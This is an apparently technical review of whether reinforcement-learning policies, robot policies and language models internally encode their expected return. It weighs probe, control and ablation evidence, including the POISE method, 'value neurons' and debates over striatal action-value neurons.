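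| Dataset | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math (mathematics) | 0.68 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.44 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.66 |
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 0.38 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.81 |
| AceCoder (coding) | 0.06 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| ToolDial (tool calls) | 0.44 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.84 |
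| IF-RLVR (following instructions) | 0.15 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.34 / 0.67 |

The probe had the higher correlation in 18 of the 20 cases and the lower average error in 16. Its correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.87. Some of the gap to a perfect correlation comes from noise in the target, which estimates the true probability by averaging only eight responses. If a model's true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a probe that predicted them exactly would reach a correlation of only about 0.89.

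These results show that a linear probe can estimate a language model's expected reward from the model's existing signals. They are much weaker evidence that the policy holds more return information than a critic can extract, because the comparison favours the probe. The critic received only the question, while the probe also used a complete attempt at answering it. The training set was also small for a critic with billions of weights. On the coding questions, the critic for Qwen3-4B had a correlation of 0.06, which suggests that it had learned almost nothing.

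### The question and the attempt

In the first version of the paper, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of the input matter by training probes for Qwen3-4B on one kind of information at a time, using mathematics questions:

| Input to the probe | Mean absolute error | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the question | 0.234 | 0.569 |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.132 | 0.821 |
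| Average entropy | 0.152 | 0.780 |
| Length of the response | 0.251 | 0.494 |
| All of the inputs except length | 0.126 | 0.838 |

Most of the probe's accuracy came from the policy's attempt at the question. Activations at the end of the reasoning predicted nearly as well as all the inputs combined, while activations at the end of the question predicted only somewhat better than response length.

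The activations at the end of the question and at the end of the reasoning come from different states, which have different expected returns. At the end of the question, the expected return is the probability that the model will answer correctly, which is what the probe predicts. By the end of the reasoning, the model has nearly settled on an answer, and the expected return is the probability that this answer is right, but the probe's target is still the average reward of other attempts. The probe might predict that average from signs that the question is hard, such as a response that wanders between approaches, even if the model never estimated its chances.

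The correlation of 0.569 therefore bears most directly on whether the policy encodes V(s) in state s. It corresponds to about 32% of the variance in the eight-response averages. If success rates were spread evenly, a perfect estimate would explain 80%, so the linear probe would be recovering roughly 40% of the explainable variance from the activations before the model begins to answer.

The critic also looks better at ranking questions when it gets the same input as the probe. On the same dataset, the critic that read only the question had a correlation of 0.676 and an error of 0.262, while the probe on the question's activations had a lower correlation and a lower error. The comparison is approximate because the results come from different tables, in which the full probe scored slightly differently (0.870 and 0.838). It suggests that fine-tuning a whole copy of the policy can extract more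 about the ranking of questions than a linear probe can read from the frozen policy.

Choi and colleagues also found a critic to be slightly more accurate than the probe. They trained the critic on a growing record of responses while the policy was learning, and compared it with the probe every 10 steps. They attribute the critic's advantage to its larger capacity and the growing amount of data.

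Entropy alone, which can be calculated from the model's output probabilities without looking inside the network, gave a correlation of 0.780. The model uses those probabilities to write text, but they tend to be more spread out on questions that are hard for it. Expected reward can therefore be decodable as a by-product of the model's uncertainty about what to write next. This may also explain the probe's strong results on activations at the end of the reasoning, since the output probabilities are computed from those activations.

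Choi and colleagues also report that the probe works well across a broad range of layers, and that a small neural network does little or no better than the probe's simple weighted sum. In the training runs, the probe had 5,123 inputs for Qwen3-4B, more than the 4,096 examples it trained on. A probe with that many weights could fit its training examples closely by chance, so only its scores on new questions are informative.

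### A baseline made from the policy's own activations

POISE then uses the probe during training, which further tests how useful the decoded estimate is. The model writes two responses to each question, and the probe's prediction from each response serves as the baseline for the other. Because each baseline is independent of the response it is applied to, it doesn't change the average gradient.

The precaution was important. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and the probe, applied to a response's own activations, predicts 0.8 when the answer is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. The advantages are then +0.2 and −0.2 instead of +0.5 and −0.5, so the model learns much less from the question. In an experiment on mathematics with Qwen3-4B, taking each baseline from the response's own activations gave an average score of 40.7, compared with 50.1 for the full method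 and 25.8 before training.

A version that predicted the baseline from the question alone scored 47.5. It used only one response per question, so it could train on twice as many questions with the same compute. The information in the question's activations was therefore good enough for effective training, even though it correlated much less with expected reward.

To isolate the benefit of predicting value, Choi and colleagues compared POISE with RLOO, which also samples two responses per question but uses the other response's reward as the baseline. When the chance of success is 50%, this baseline is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it adds noise. Across 17 benchmarks, POISE scored 1.68 points higher than RLOO on Qwen3-4B and 1.60 points higher on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. It also had lower estimated gradient variance on Qwen3-4B throughout training.

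On the same benchmarks, POISE scored 0.86 and 0.59 points higher than PPO with a separate critic as large as the policy. These gaps are small, and the methods differed in other ways, including the number of responses per question. The result suggests that the policy's activations provide about as good a baseline as a full critic, with much less compute.

A probe's estimate can be useful for training even if the policy does not use it. The training algorithm uses the probe's output to adjust the policy's weights, but the policy does not receive that output when it answers a question.

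The evidence also covers only one estimate per question. Expected return rises when a model finds a good approach partway through a solution and falls when it makes a mistake, and a value function has to track those changes. POISE gives every token in a response the same advantage, and Choi and colleagues leave token-level estimates to future work. They describe a related method that estimates a state's value by averaging the returns of the nearest states in the policy's hidden-state space. The method depends on similar activations leading to similar returns and requires many responses per question.

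### Whether the signal comes from reinforcement learning

A probe's success on a released model is weak evidence about the effect of critic-free training unless we know the model's training history, including whether any critic shared its layers. The comparison of four models does not control for this history.

The clearest cases are the two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. DeepSeek trained these smaller models to imitate the written reasoning of its larger model, DeepSeek-R1, without any reinforcement learning of their own. Probes on them had correlations between 0.56 and 0.84, about the same range as for the other two models. So expected reward can be decodable in a policy that learned by imitation, without a critic or a reward, though the larger model's reinforcement learning could still have influenced the text that the smaller ones copied.

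The OLMo-3 experiment started from a checkpoint that the model's developers released just before their own stage of reinforcement learning with checkable answers. POISE improved on RLOO there too, which suggests that the probe could read something useful from the start or soon after. But for the first 16 steps, the algorithm used the other response's reward as the baseline while it collected examples for the probe, so the experiment can't rule out a small contribution from those steps.

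The error that Choi and colleagues report during OLMo-3's training doesn't settle the question either. It rose in the early steps and then mostly stayed between 0.34 and 0.36, measured against rewards from a small number of responses. With such noisy targets, even a constant prediction can have a low average error. The average reward was about 0.28 at the start of training, so a probe that always predicted 0 would have had an error of only about 0.28. A correlation on the starting checkpoint would be more informative.

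If the signal exists before reinforcement learning, the reward probably didn't create it. This fits the earlier point that a model rewarded only for correct answers, with no option to decline or start again, doesn't need to estimate its chance of success. Pretraining on text is a more likely source, because predicting the next word well requires a model to represent how difficult and how predictable a passage is.

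Further training without a critic's gradient did not remove the signal. Every 40 steps, Choi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write eight responses to each question in a validation set and compared the probe's predictions with the average rewards. Both the error and the correlation stayed stable throughout training. Early in training, the average reward on the training questions rose from about 0.45 to 0.65, so the quantity the probe had to predict was changing.

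However, the algorithm also refitted the probe after each step, using the latest responses and a store of recent ones. The result therefore shows that some weighted sum of the activations predicted expected reward at each stage, but not that the same sum did so throughout. If the policy had a fixed internal estimate that its later layers relied on, a probe fitted at the start should keep working for at least some time. Freezing such a probe and tracking its accuracy over training would test this.

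In the first version of the paper, Choi and colleagues also checked how well the estimate held up by comparing the variance of the advantages with that of the rewards. After the initial phase, the variance of the advantages was about 30% smaller, which is roughly the baseline's R² against individual rewards. Because each reward is either 0 or 1, even a perfect baseline would reduce the variance by only a third if success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real success rates may be less evenly spread, and if many questions were almost always right or almost always wrong, a perfect baseline could do much better.

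### Evolved policies

None of these experiments tested a policy trained from random weights with plain REINFORCE or evolution strategies. Such a policy would be a cleaner test than a language model, because it has no pretraining from which it could have learned about difficulty.

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) studied what evolved agents pay attention to. Their agents divide the screen into small overlapping patches and rank them by importance using a simple attention mechanism, which scores how relevant the patches are to one another. Only the highest-ranked patches provide input to the controller that chooses the action. Ordinary gradient methods can't easily train through this selection step, but evolution doesn't need gradients.

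With fewer than 4,000 parameters, the agents averaged 914 points in a car-racing game (900 counts as solved) and 1,125 in a Doom-based game about avoiding fireballs (750 counts as solved). In the racing game, the agent attends mostly to the edges of the road and shifts its attention to a turn before changing direction. In the Doom game, it attends to fireballs and monsters.

This shows which parts of the screen affect the agent's actions, but not whether the agent estimates return. An agent would need to look at the fireballs whether it predicted how long it would survive or simply moved away from the nearest one. Likewise, looking ahead to a turn helps with steering whether or not the agent predicts how many points it will earn on the rest of the track.

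A return probe on agents like these would need a baseline, because the fireballs' positions already help predict how long the agent will survive. The controller receives only a small part of the screen, so a researcher could fit the same probe to the selected patches and check whether the controller's activations predict survival any better. Tang and colleagues built this bottleneck to make agents easier to interpret and better at handling irrelevant changes in the scene. It would also leave an evolved agent far less room than a language model has for return information it doesn't need.

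## Whether the decoded return was computed by the policy or already present in its input

Probes have decoded return from policies that no critic's gradient has reached, but several of those probes might have succeeded on a network that never computed expected return. Entropy alone predicted a language model's success rate well, and on the simulated nerve cell a memory that held only the system's state would have explained 87% of the variance in the co-state. Sceptics can argue from these cases that return will be decodable from almost any network that keeps most of its input, so decoding it is weak evidence of what the policy computed.

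### Return in networks that never compute it

For a fixed policy, the state determines V(s). If a network observes the whole state and one of its layers responds differently to every observation, that layer's activations also determine V(s), even if the weights are random. Activations that depend only on the observation can't contain more information about return than the observation does. A probe of unlimited power could therefore score equally well on the raw observation, an untrained network's activations and a skilled policy's activations. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the consensus among researchers who study probing is that a probe's score is meaningful only relative to a declared control.

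A linear probe is a more demanding test because information can be present in a form it can't decode, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes. A weighted sum of pixels can rarely recover return from a raw image, so if a weighted sum of the policy's activations can, the policy has done part of the computation.

However, even an untrained layer can make expected return easier to decode with a linear probe. In the earlier gamble with a chance p of winning a prize z, the best linear fit to p × z from p and z had an R² of 0.86. Suppose a random layer contains two units that output (p + z)² and (p − z)². A quarter of the difference between them is exactly p × z, so a linear probe on this layer would have an R² of 1. Real random units won't compute these exact functions, but a wide layer gives the probe thousands of nonlinear functions of the input, and some weighted sum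 of them is often close to p × z.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) measured this effect in a policy trained on reward to build molecules. A linear probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained policy and 0.581 on an untrained network of the same shape. For every property tested, the untrained network came within 0.036 of the trained one. Training had clearly worked, because only the trained policy produced high-reward molecules, but the probes could not detect what it had changed.

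Probes can sometimes detect the effect of training. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) probed networks that learn to compute a function of a number from its digits. In base 8, the last digit determines the remainder on division by 2, 4 or 8, and a probe could decode these remainders directly from the input digits. The leading digit of the output depends on several input digits, and early in training it was already easier to decode from the network being trained than from a random one. If a policy computed return, return should likewise be much easier to decode from the policy than from its input or an untrained copy.

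### Robot policies trained only by imitation

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, looked for return in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. VLAs learn by copying demonstrated actions, so they are not trained to predict success.

The data came from 1,400 simulated episodes (311,719 frames) in which a robot arm did tasks such as pushing a plate or putting a wine bottle on a rack. Zhang and colleagues labelled each frame 0.99^k if the episode succeeded k steps later, and 0 if the episode failed. A frame 10 steps before success got 0.90, and one 100 steps before got 0.37.

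They then fitted linear probes to each network's activations and tested them on new episodes of tasks the probes had been fitted on and on tasks they had never seen. For comparison, they probed DINOv2 and CLIP, two general image models not trained to control robots. They also tried a random projection, which multiplies its input by fixed random weights, and proprioception, the robot's readings of its own position. The table gives R² for the best layer or feature of each type.

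| Source of features | New episodes, familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (robot policy) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5 (robot policy) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (image model) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (image and text model) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Pi0 (robot policy) | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Proprioception | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Progress through the episode | 0.03 | 0.03 |
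| Task identity | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policies encode information about success that imitation training did not explicitly require. The scores support this, but most of the signal doesn't depend on having learned to act. The random projection explains 0.557 of the variance, and Pi0.5 explains a further 0.181, or about 41% of the remainder. Pi0.5 explains only about 15% of the variance that DINOv2 leaves unexplained. On unseen tasks, these two figures fall to 26% and 8%. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) similarly adjusts its probe scores for an untrained model's baseline.

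Even the 15% may not come from learning to act, because Zhang and colleagues could pick the best of several layers for each robot policy, while DINOv2 and CLIP each had a single entry. Pi0.5's lead may also come from the image and text data used to train its vision-language model.

In Pi0.5, return was most decodable from the vision encoder, which processes images before the instruction comes in. The encoder therefore had no access to the goal, except through hints in the image such as where the arm was heading. Expected return depends on the goal, since a plate in the right place is a success if the task was to push the plate and irrelevant if it was to open a drawer.

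Later layers do receive the instruction, so Zhang and colleagues tested a probe on them by keeping each image and swapping its instruction for another. If the probe were decoding an estimate of return for the stated goal, its score should usually fall when the instruction no longer matched what the robot was doing. The original instruction scored higher in only 54% of pairs. On the wine rack task it scored higher in 91% of pairs and averaged 1.24 higher, while on the top drawer task it scored higher in 9% and averaged 1.40 lower. These shifts are too large to be changes in return, because the labels only run from 0 to 1. The probe was not trained on mismatched pairs, which may explain the extreme outputs, but the test gives little sign of an estimate tied to the goal.

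Every network was probed on the same episodes with the same labels, including DINOv2, which takes no actions and so has no return of its own. The probes therefore predicted how well an episode went under whichever policy controlled it, which may differ from the probed network's own expected return.

Pi0 is an exception. Its features did worse than the random projection, so a trained policy can lose return information that random weights preserve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Pi0 lost this information by specialising in action generation. The result counts against the claim that any network will keep return information and, if Pi0 handles these tasks well, against the claim that a good policy must encode it.

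The probes also transferred poorly on another benchmark, RobotWin. Those trained on Pi0.5's vision features reached an R² of 0.87 on new episodes of familiar tasks but −0.85 on unseen tasks, far worse than guessing the mean. This would happen if the probes had learned what success looks like in each task. If the policy had a single internal estimate of return, encoded the same way for every task, the probes should have transferred better.

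### Matching the task and the moment

Time could explain part of the high scores. The progress baseline in the table is the elapsed fraction of the episode, t/T, but the number of elapsed steps, t, might score much higher. Most successful episodes ended in under 150 steps, while the average episode lasted about 223 and the limit was 300. If failed episodes usually ran to the limit, a frame from step 200 almost certainly came from a failure. Zhang and colleagues also tried the remaining fraction, (T − t)/T, but that is 1 minus the progress, so a linear probe must score the same with either.

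To control for what the task and step reveal about return, the probes were tested on pairs of frames from the same task and the same step, with labels at least 0.2 apart. The main Pi0.5 probe gave the better frame a higher score in 94% of 4,605 pairs, and ten probes with different layers and random seeds averaged 92%. A probe that used only the task and step would give both frames the same score and get 50%.

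This rules out the task and the clock as explanations, but not visible progress. Suppose two episodes of pushing a plate are both at step 60. One will succeed 10 steps later, so its label is 0.90, and the other 60 steps later, so its label is 0.55. In the first, the plate is probably almost in place, and in the second the arm may not have touched it yet. Any network that preserves the plate's position would order this pair correctly. Running the same test on DINOv2 and the random projection would show how much of the 92% comes from the policy.

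The shuffled-label control in this test doesn't answer this question either. Zhang and colleagues randomly swapped which frame of each pair counted as the better one, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it would for any probe, whatever it had learned. An informative version would refit the probe on shuffled labels.

### Choosing actions with the probe

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to choose Pi0.5's actions on three tasks that the policy usually failed. At each decision the policy proposed 16 short sequences of movements. For each one, the researchers reset the simulator to the current moment and ran the first five movements. They recorded whether the task had succeeded, the simulator's reward and the probe's score for the resulting observation. If any candidates succeeded, they took the one with the highest probe score. Otherwise they took the one with the highest sum of rescaled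 reward and rescaled probe score.

| Task | Episodes | Policy's default action | Random candidate | Candidate chosen with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push plate | 300 | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Wine rack | 300 | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open middle drawer | 150 | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

On the plate task, 7 of the 17.7 points gained came from sampling alone, because a random candidate already beat the default action. The other 10.7 points can't be credited to the probe alone, since the selector also used the simulator's reward and success signals. Running the selector with those signals but without the probe would separate their effects. If the simulator gives no reward until the task succeeds, most of the choices must have depended on the probe, which would make its contribution larger.

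Even so, a useful probe score fits the by-product view. The probe scored observations from after the movements, which Pi0.5 doesn't see when it chooses. The experiment shows that features of a future scene help predict success, and a probe on DINOv2 might have chosen nearly as well. The experiment left Pi0.5's activations unchanged, so it didn't test whether the policy's choices depend on them. The method is far too slow for a real robot, taking about 480 seconds per episode compared with 22 for the default action, and a real robot can't return the scene to its earlier state to try each of 16 options. Zhang and colleagues therefore present it as a diagnostic tool.

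### Action-value neurons in the striatum

Neuroscientists had a similar dispute over the striatum, a brain region important for learning from reward. Many studies reported that 10% to 40% of its neurons encode action values. Researchers usually recorded neurons while an animal chose repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward changed between blocks of trials. They fitted a Q-learning model to the animal's choices to estimate the two action values (Q1 and Q2) on every trial. They then called a neuron an action-value neuron if its firing correlated significantly with exactly one of the two values.

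Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, found two ways for neurons that don't encode action values to pass this test, one of which is slow drift in their firing rates. They simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random, independently of the task, and the test classified 42% of them as action-value neurons. It classified the same share of simulated neurons that did encode action values. They also paired real recordings with action values from unrelated simulated sessions. The test identified action-value neurons in 36% of recordings from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats.

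Drift causes this because action values also change slowly. Two unrelated quantities that both drift will often appear correlated, and the standard significance test assumes independent trials. Longer recordings are expected to increase the share of drifting neurons that pass the test, because the threshold for a significant correlation falls as trials are added.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein therefore compared each neuron's correlation with action values from its own session to its correlations with action values from other sessions. In recordings from the rat basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, this stricter test reduced the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%, when chance would give about 2%. But the test also detected only 29% of the simulated neurons that did encode action values.

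The other problem, which bears more directly on trained policies, is that a policy that stores no values can look as if it contains action values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a REINFORCE learner whose single weight sets the probability of choosing option 1, then simulated neurons that fire in proportion to this probability. The standard method classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. The probability rises with Q1 and falls with Q2, so the firing correlates with both, but noise often leaves only one correlation significant, and the neuron then appears to encode a single action value.

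They proposed testing the sum of the two values as well as the difference. Their simulated task had four pairs of reward probabilities, including (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.1). The first option is better by 0.4 in both pairs, so a neuron that tracks only the preference should respond equally to both. The sums, however, are 1.4 and 0.6. In simulations with the pairs mixed at random from trial to trial, 47% of true action-value neurons correlated with the sum, compared with 6% of policy neurons, where 5% would be expected by chance.

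Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalysing their earlier recordings from rats and monkeys with several tests that allow for drift. Action-value signals remained above chance in most of the brain areas they examined, but not in the dorsolateral striatum of rats. They argue that comparing a neuron's activity with values from other sessions is too strict a test for their experiments, because every session had a similar structure. The values in one session therefore resembled those in others, and a real action-value neuron would correlate with both.

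Individual neurons mixed several signals. Depending on the brain area, 26% to 63% of the action-value neurons also followed the sum of the two values, and 13% to 43% followed the difference. The sum was generally the stronger signal in rats, which a pure preference signal can't explain.

The rats' two options had reward probabilities of 0.72 and 0.12 in some blocks and 0.63 and 0.21 in others, in either order. Both pairs add up to 0.84, so the estimated sum varied largely because the animal's recent choices and rewards varied. A neuron that only tracked recent rewards, or the motivation they produce, could correlate with the estimated sum without representing the value of either option. In the monkey experiments, the values changed at random from trial to trial, which avoids the drift problem, and the results were similarly mixed.

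Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, recorded 5,109 striatal neurons in mice that turned a wheel left or right to earn stimulation of their dopamine neurons, and found that 20.2% encoded action values when measured against a comparison that preserved slow drifts. This answers the first objection better than the older studies did. The second remains, because value-learning models and REINFORCE-type models fitted the mice's choices equally well and gave similar estimates on each trial. One option earned stimulation 70% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities then swapped, so their sum was constant here too.

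*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* gives this distinction less weight, arguing that a policy learned by policy gradient conveys value because it shows which actions maximise expected reward. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein accept that a policy correlates with the difference in value, but they ask whether the brain computes the values and uses them to decide. The correlation can't settle that question because it is consistent with either answer.

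### Controls for a convincing probe

These cases suggest six controls for a claim that a policy computes its expected return. Each one catches a different error:

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Probe an untrained network of the same shape | Crediting training with return information that random layers pass on |
| Probe the raw input | Crediting the policy with return that the observation already displays |
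| Refit the probe on shuffled returns | Mistaking the probe's ability to memorise for information in the activations |
| Match or resample for time and task | Reading a clock, a task label or slow drift as return |
| Test all agents on one common set of states | Mistaking differences in what the agents saw for differences between their networks |
| Compare states with the same best action but different returns | Reading the chosen action as return |

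The raw-input control is easy to make too weak. A linear probe on pixels can't locate an enemy or a coin, so nearly any trained network will beat it. A stronger control also trains a separate network to predict return from the same input. That network's score is a rough ceiling, and the policy's probe score can be placed between the untrained network's score and this ceiling. An image model such as DINOv2 is a useful intermediate comparison because it shows how much of the probe score comes from general visual processing.

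Shuffling needs similar care. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks for language, which assign labels at random to types of input so that a probe can learn them only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The equivalent for return would be to swap whole sequences of returns between episodes, so that a probe could succeed only by recognising individual episodes. Memorisation is a real risk for probes such as the one in POISE, which had more weights than training examples.

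Splitting the data by frame would let a probe benefit from the same kind of memorising, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by keeping related episodes on one side of the split. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* reports that even a proper split doesn't remove slow drift. That study tried to decode a slowly changing expectation from neural activity. For each real session, it generated 1,000 artificial ones from the same random process and counted a result only if the real session scored unusually high compared with them. The same method would work for an agent whose return changes slowly over an episode.

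Location can also be a proxy for return, because an animal or agent seeking a reward in a fixed place has higher expected return near it. *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* reports that 22.9% of 5,273 location-sensitive neurons in the mouse cortex appeared to encode state value. If the neurons' preferred locations had been spread evenly across the arena, 17.9% would have appeared to do so by chance. A map of the arena would therefore be expected to produce most of the apparent value coding.

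Comparing agents on common states matters because R² depends on how much return varies in the data. Suppose a probe's mean squared error is 0.1 for two agents. If state values have a variance of 1 in the first agent's data and 0.2 in the second's, R² is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Garcin and colleagues measured each agent on its own play, which the critic influences. Even with common states, each agent needs its own labels because V depends on the policy, so researchers would have to run every policy many times from each state and average the returns.

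The last control bears most directly on whether the policy computed the return. The first and last parts on the assembly line make such a pair when both are sound. But the number of remaining parts is visible in the input, so a probe that told them apart might still be reading the input.

A harder test could use pairs of mazes with the same correct first move and the same straight-line distance to the exit, but with paths of 20 and 40 steps. With a prize of 1, the returns are about 0.82 and 0.67, and telling them apart requires tracing the route. If a probe ordered many such pairs correctly on a trained policy and failed on an untrained copy, the policy would very probably have computed the length of the path. Varying the prize between mazes could also separate return from distance. Doubling the prize doubles the return without changing the path or the first move, so a policy that represented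 only distance would have the same activations for both prizes.

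## Whether the policy uses the return information it carries

A policy could pass all of these controls without using its estimate of return, just as the actor in the two-unit network did not use the critic's feature. A probe can't detect this because it only reads activations. To test whether actions depend on the estimate, researchers change the activations while the policy runs and observe how its actions change, if at all.

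### Deleting, adding and swapping

Take the maze agent that can quit for 0.5, and suppose that one of its units, v, holds its expected return. Thirty steps from the exit, v is 0.74 and the agent walks on. A hundred steps away, v is 0.37 and the agent quits. Researchers can edit v in three ways:

- **Deletion**, or ablation, sets the unit to a fixed value, usually 0. An agent that relied on v would then quit everywhere, even one step from the exit.
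- **Steering** adds a vector to the activations, often along the direction that a probe found. Subtracting 0.3 from v at thirty steps leaves 0.44, so the agent should quit.
- **Swapping**, or activation patching, runs the policy in one situation with some activations copied from another. With v copied from a hundred steps away, the agent should quit at thirty.

If the agent's choice doesn't depend on v, none of these edits should change it. Researchers who think a policy needs no estimate of return would expect no change in most tasks. Those who think a good policy must carry return information would expect changes, mainly in choices where the level of return matters, such as quitting, declining to answer or starting again.

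An agent that tracked only its distance from the exit would behave the same way under all three edits. Varying the prize helps separate return from distance here, as it can in a probe test. Thirty steps from a prize of 0.6, the expected return is 0.44. Copying activations from that maze into one with a prize of 1 at the same distance should make the agent quit if the layer holds return, and should change nothing if it holds only distance. The agent would also quit if the layer held distance and prize separately, so the test can't distinguish that case from a layer that holds return.

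Every edit also needs a matched control, because a network can fail just from receiving activations unlike any seen in training. Suppose steering along a probe's direction cuts accuracy from 75% to 60%. If steering along a random vector of the same length cuts it to 61%, the drop comes mostly from the size of the edit, not its direction. For deletion, the usual control removes the same number of randomly chosen units. This is a weaker match, because deleting a unit whose activation is usually near 50 is a much bigger change than deleting one usually near 0.1.

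### "Value neurons" in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for individual units that carry expected return and then deleted them. When rewards are 1 or 0, as in POISE, the value of a partial response is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

Xu and colleagues cite, only as motivation for the search, the relation between log-probabilities and advantages in policies trained with an entropy bonus. That relation does not determine V, so it gives little reason to expect V in the activations.

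The probe is a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units that takes one layer's activations and predicts value at every token. Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains it to reduce the TD error, the same one-step error that PPO uses to estimate advantages. Training pushes the prediction at the last token toward the reward, and each earlier prediction toward the next one multiplied by a discount factor very close to 1.

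To see how many units the probe needs, Xu and colleagues ranked the layer's units by the total size of the probe's weights on each and removed the lowest-ranked ones in stages. They tested each reduced probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They measured AUC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUC barely fell even when about 1% of the units remained, and they call these remaining units value neurons.

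The value neurons had a modest average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better on both benchmarks. At the end of a finished response, the AUC was mostly above 0.8. The flat curve shows only that 1% of the units is enough, and the other 99% may hold the same information.

Xu and colleagues then zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a 7-billion-parameter model that scores 75.2% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. For comparison, they zeroed the same share of units chosen in four other ways: at random, by a similar probe trained to predict the next token, by the size of the network's weights, and by Wanda, a method for shrinking networks that also considers how active the units are. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

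| Layer | Value neurons | Random units | Next-token units | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |

Deleting a random 1% of a layer's units lowered performance by less than two points in every layer, so deleting that many units isn't harmful in itself. Deleting the units chosen by Wanda, the strongest control, lowered performance by 27 points in layer 3, which shows that units can matter a great deal without being selected for value. Deleting the value neurons in that layer lowered performance by more than twice as much.

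The fall to 1.2% on MATH500 is interesting, but its size suggests that the deletion broke something more basic than the model's estimate of success. MATH500 doesn't let a model decline a question, so a model that had lost only that estimate should still be able to write most of the solutions it wrote before, though it might check its work less often or fail to start again when it should.

### Reasoning and recall

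Deleting the value neurons in layer 2 also cut accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and from 82.2% to 66.2% on the ARC science questions. Accuracy changed little on two tests of factual recall, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on PopQA and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on EntityQuestions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

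However, a recall question also has an expected return, namely the chance that the model remembers the fact. The comparison is therefore between reasoning and recall, which also differ in other ways, including length. Suppose a deletion adds a 0.1% chance, at each token, of an error that makes the answer wrong. A 400-token solution would then avoid such errors 67% of the time, and a five-token answer 99.5% of the time. Testing a long task that needs no judgement about success, such as copying out a passage, would help to separate the effect of length from the effect of losing return information.

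Xu and colleagues also looked for what they call dopamine neurons, units that track how the chance of success changes from one paragraph of a solution to the next. They estimated that chance by having the model finish the solution several times from each point. The signal was faint even when they kept only paragraphs where the chance moved by more than 0.3, with the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the changes averaging 0.28 across layers. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had found features in Llama 3 70B that closely match TD errors when the model solves reinforcement-learning problems in its prompt.

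Deleting the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers of a 14-billion-parameter model changed the pattern of one dopamine neuron, while deleting a random 20% left it mostly intact. Xu and colleagues read this as a sign that value neurons and dopamine neurons work together. But deleting 1% of value neurons had halved the smaller model's accuracy, so deleting 20% would probably disturb many later units, whatever they represent.

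### Why deletion can hurt when the units don't mean value

Zero is often far outside a unit's normal range. Suppose a unit stays near 50, falling to 49 on hard questions and rising to 51 on easy ones, so that a probe can predict difficulty from it. Setting the unit to 0 removes that signal but also moves the unit by 25 times the width of its normal range. Setting it to 50 would remove the same signal and hardly disturb the rest of the network.

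Deleting a unit also affects other units, because language models divide a layer's activations by their overall size before later layers use them. For example, two units with activations 3 and 4 have an overall size of 5, so division turns them into 0.6 and 0.8. Setting the 4 to zero reduces the overall size to 3, so the other unit's activation after division rises from 0.6 to 1.

Wu, Gurnee and colleagues describe "entropy neurons", which write into directions that the model's output layer ignores. These units work mainly by changing the overall size of the activations, which scales down the scores of the possible next tokens. Such a unit can influence what the model writes without giving later layers any information about expected return.

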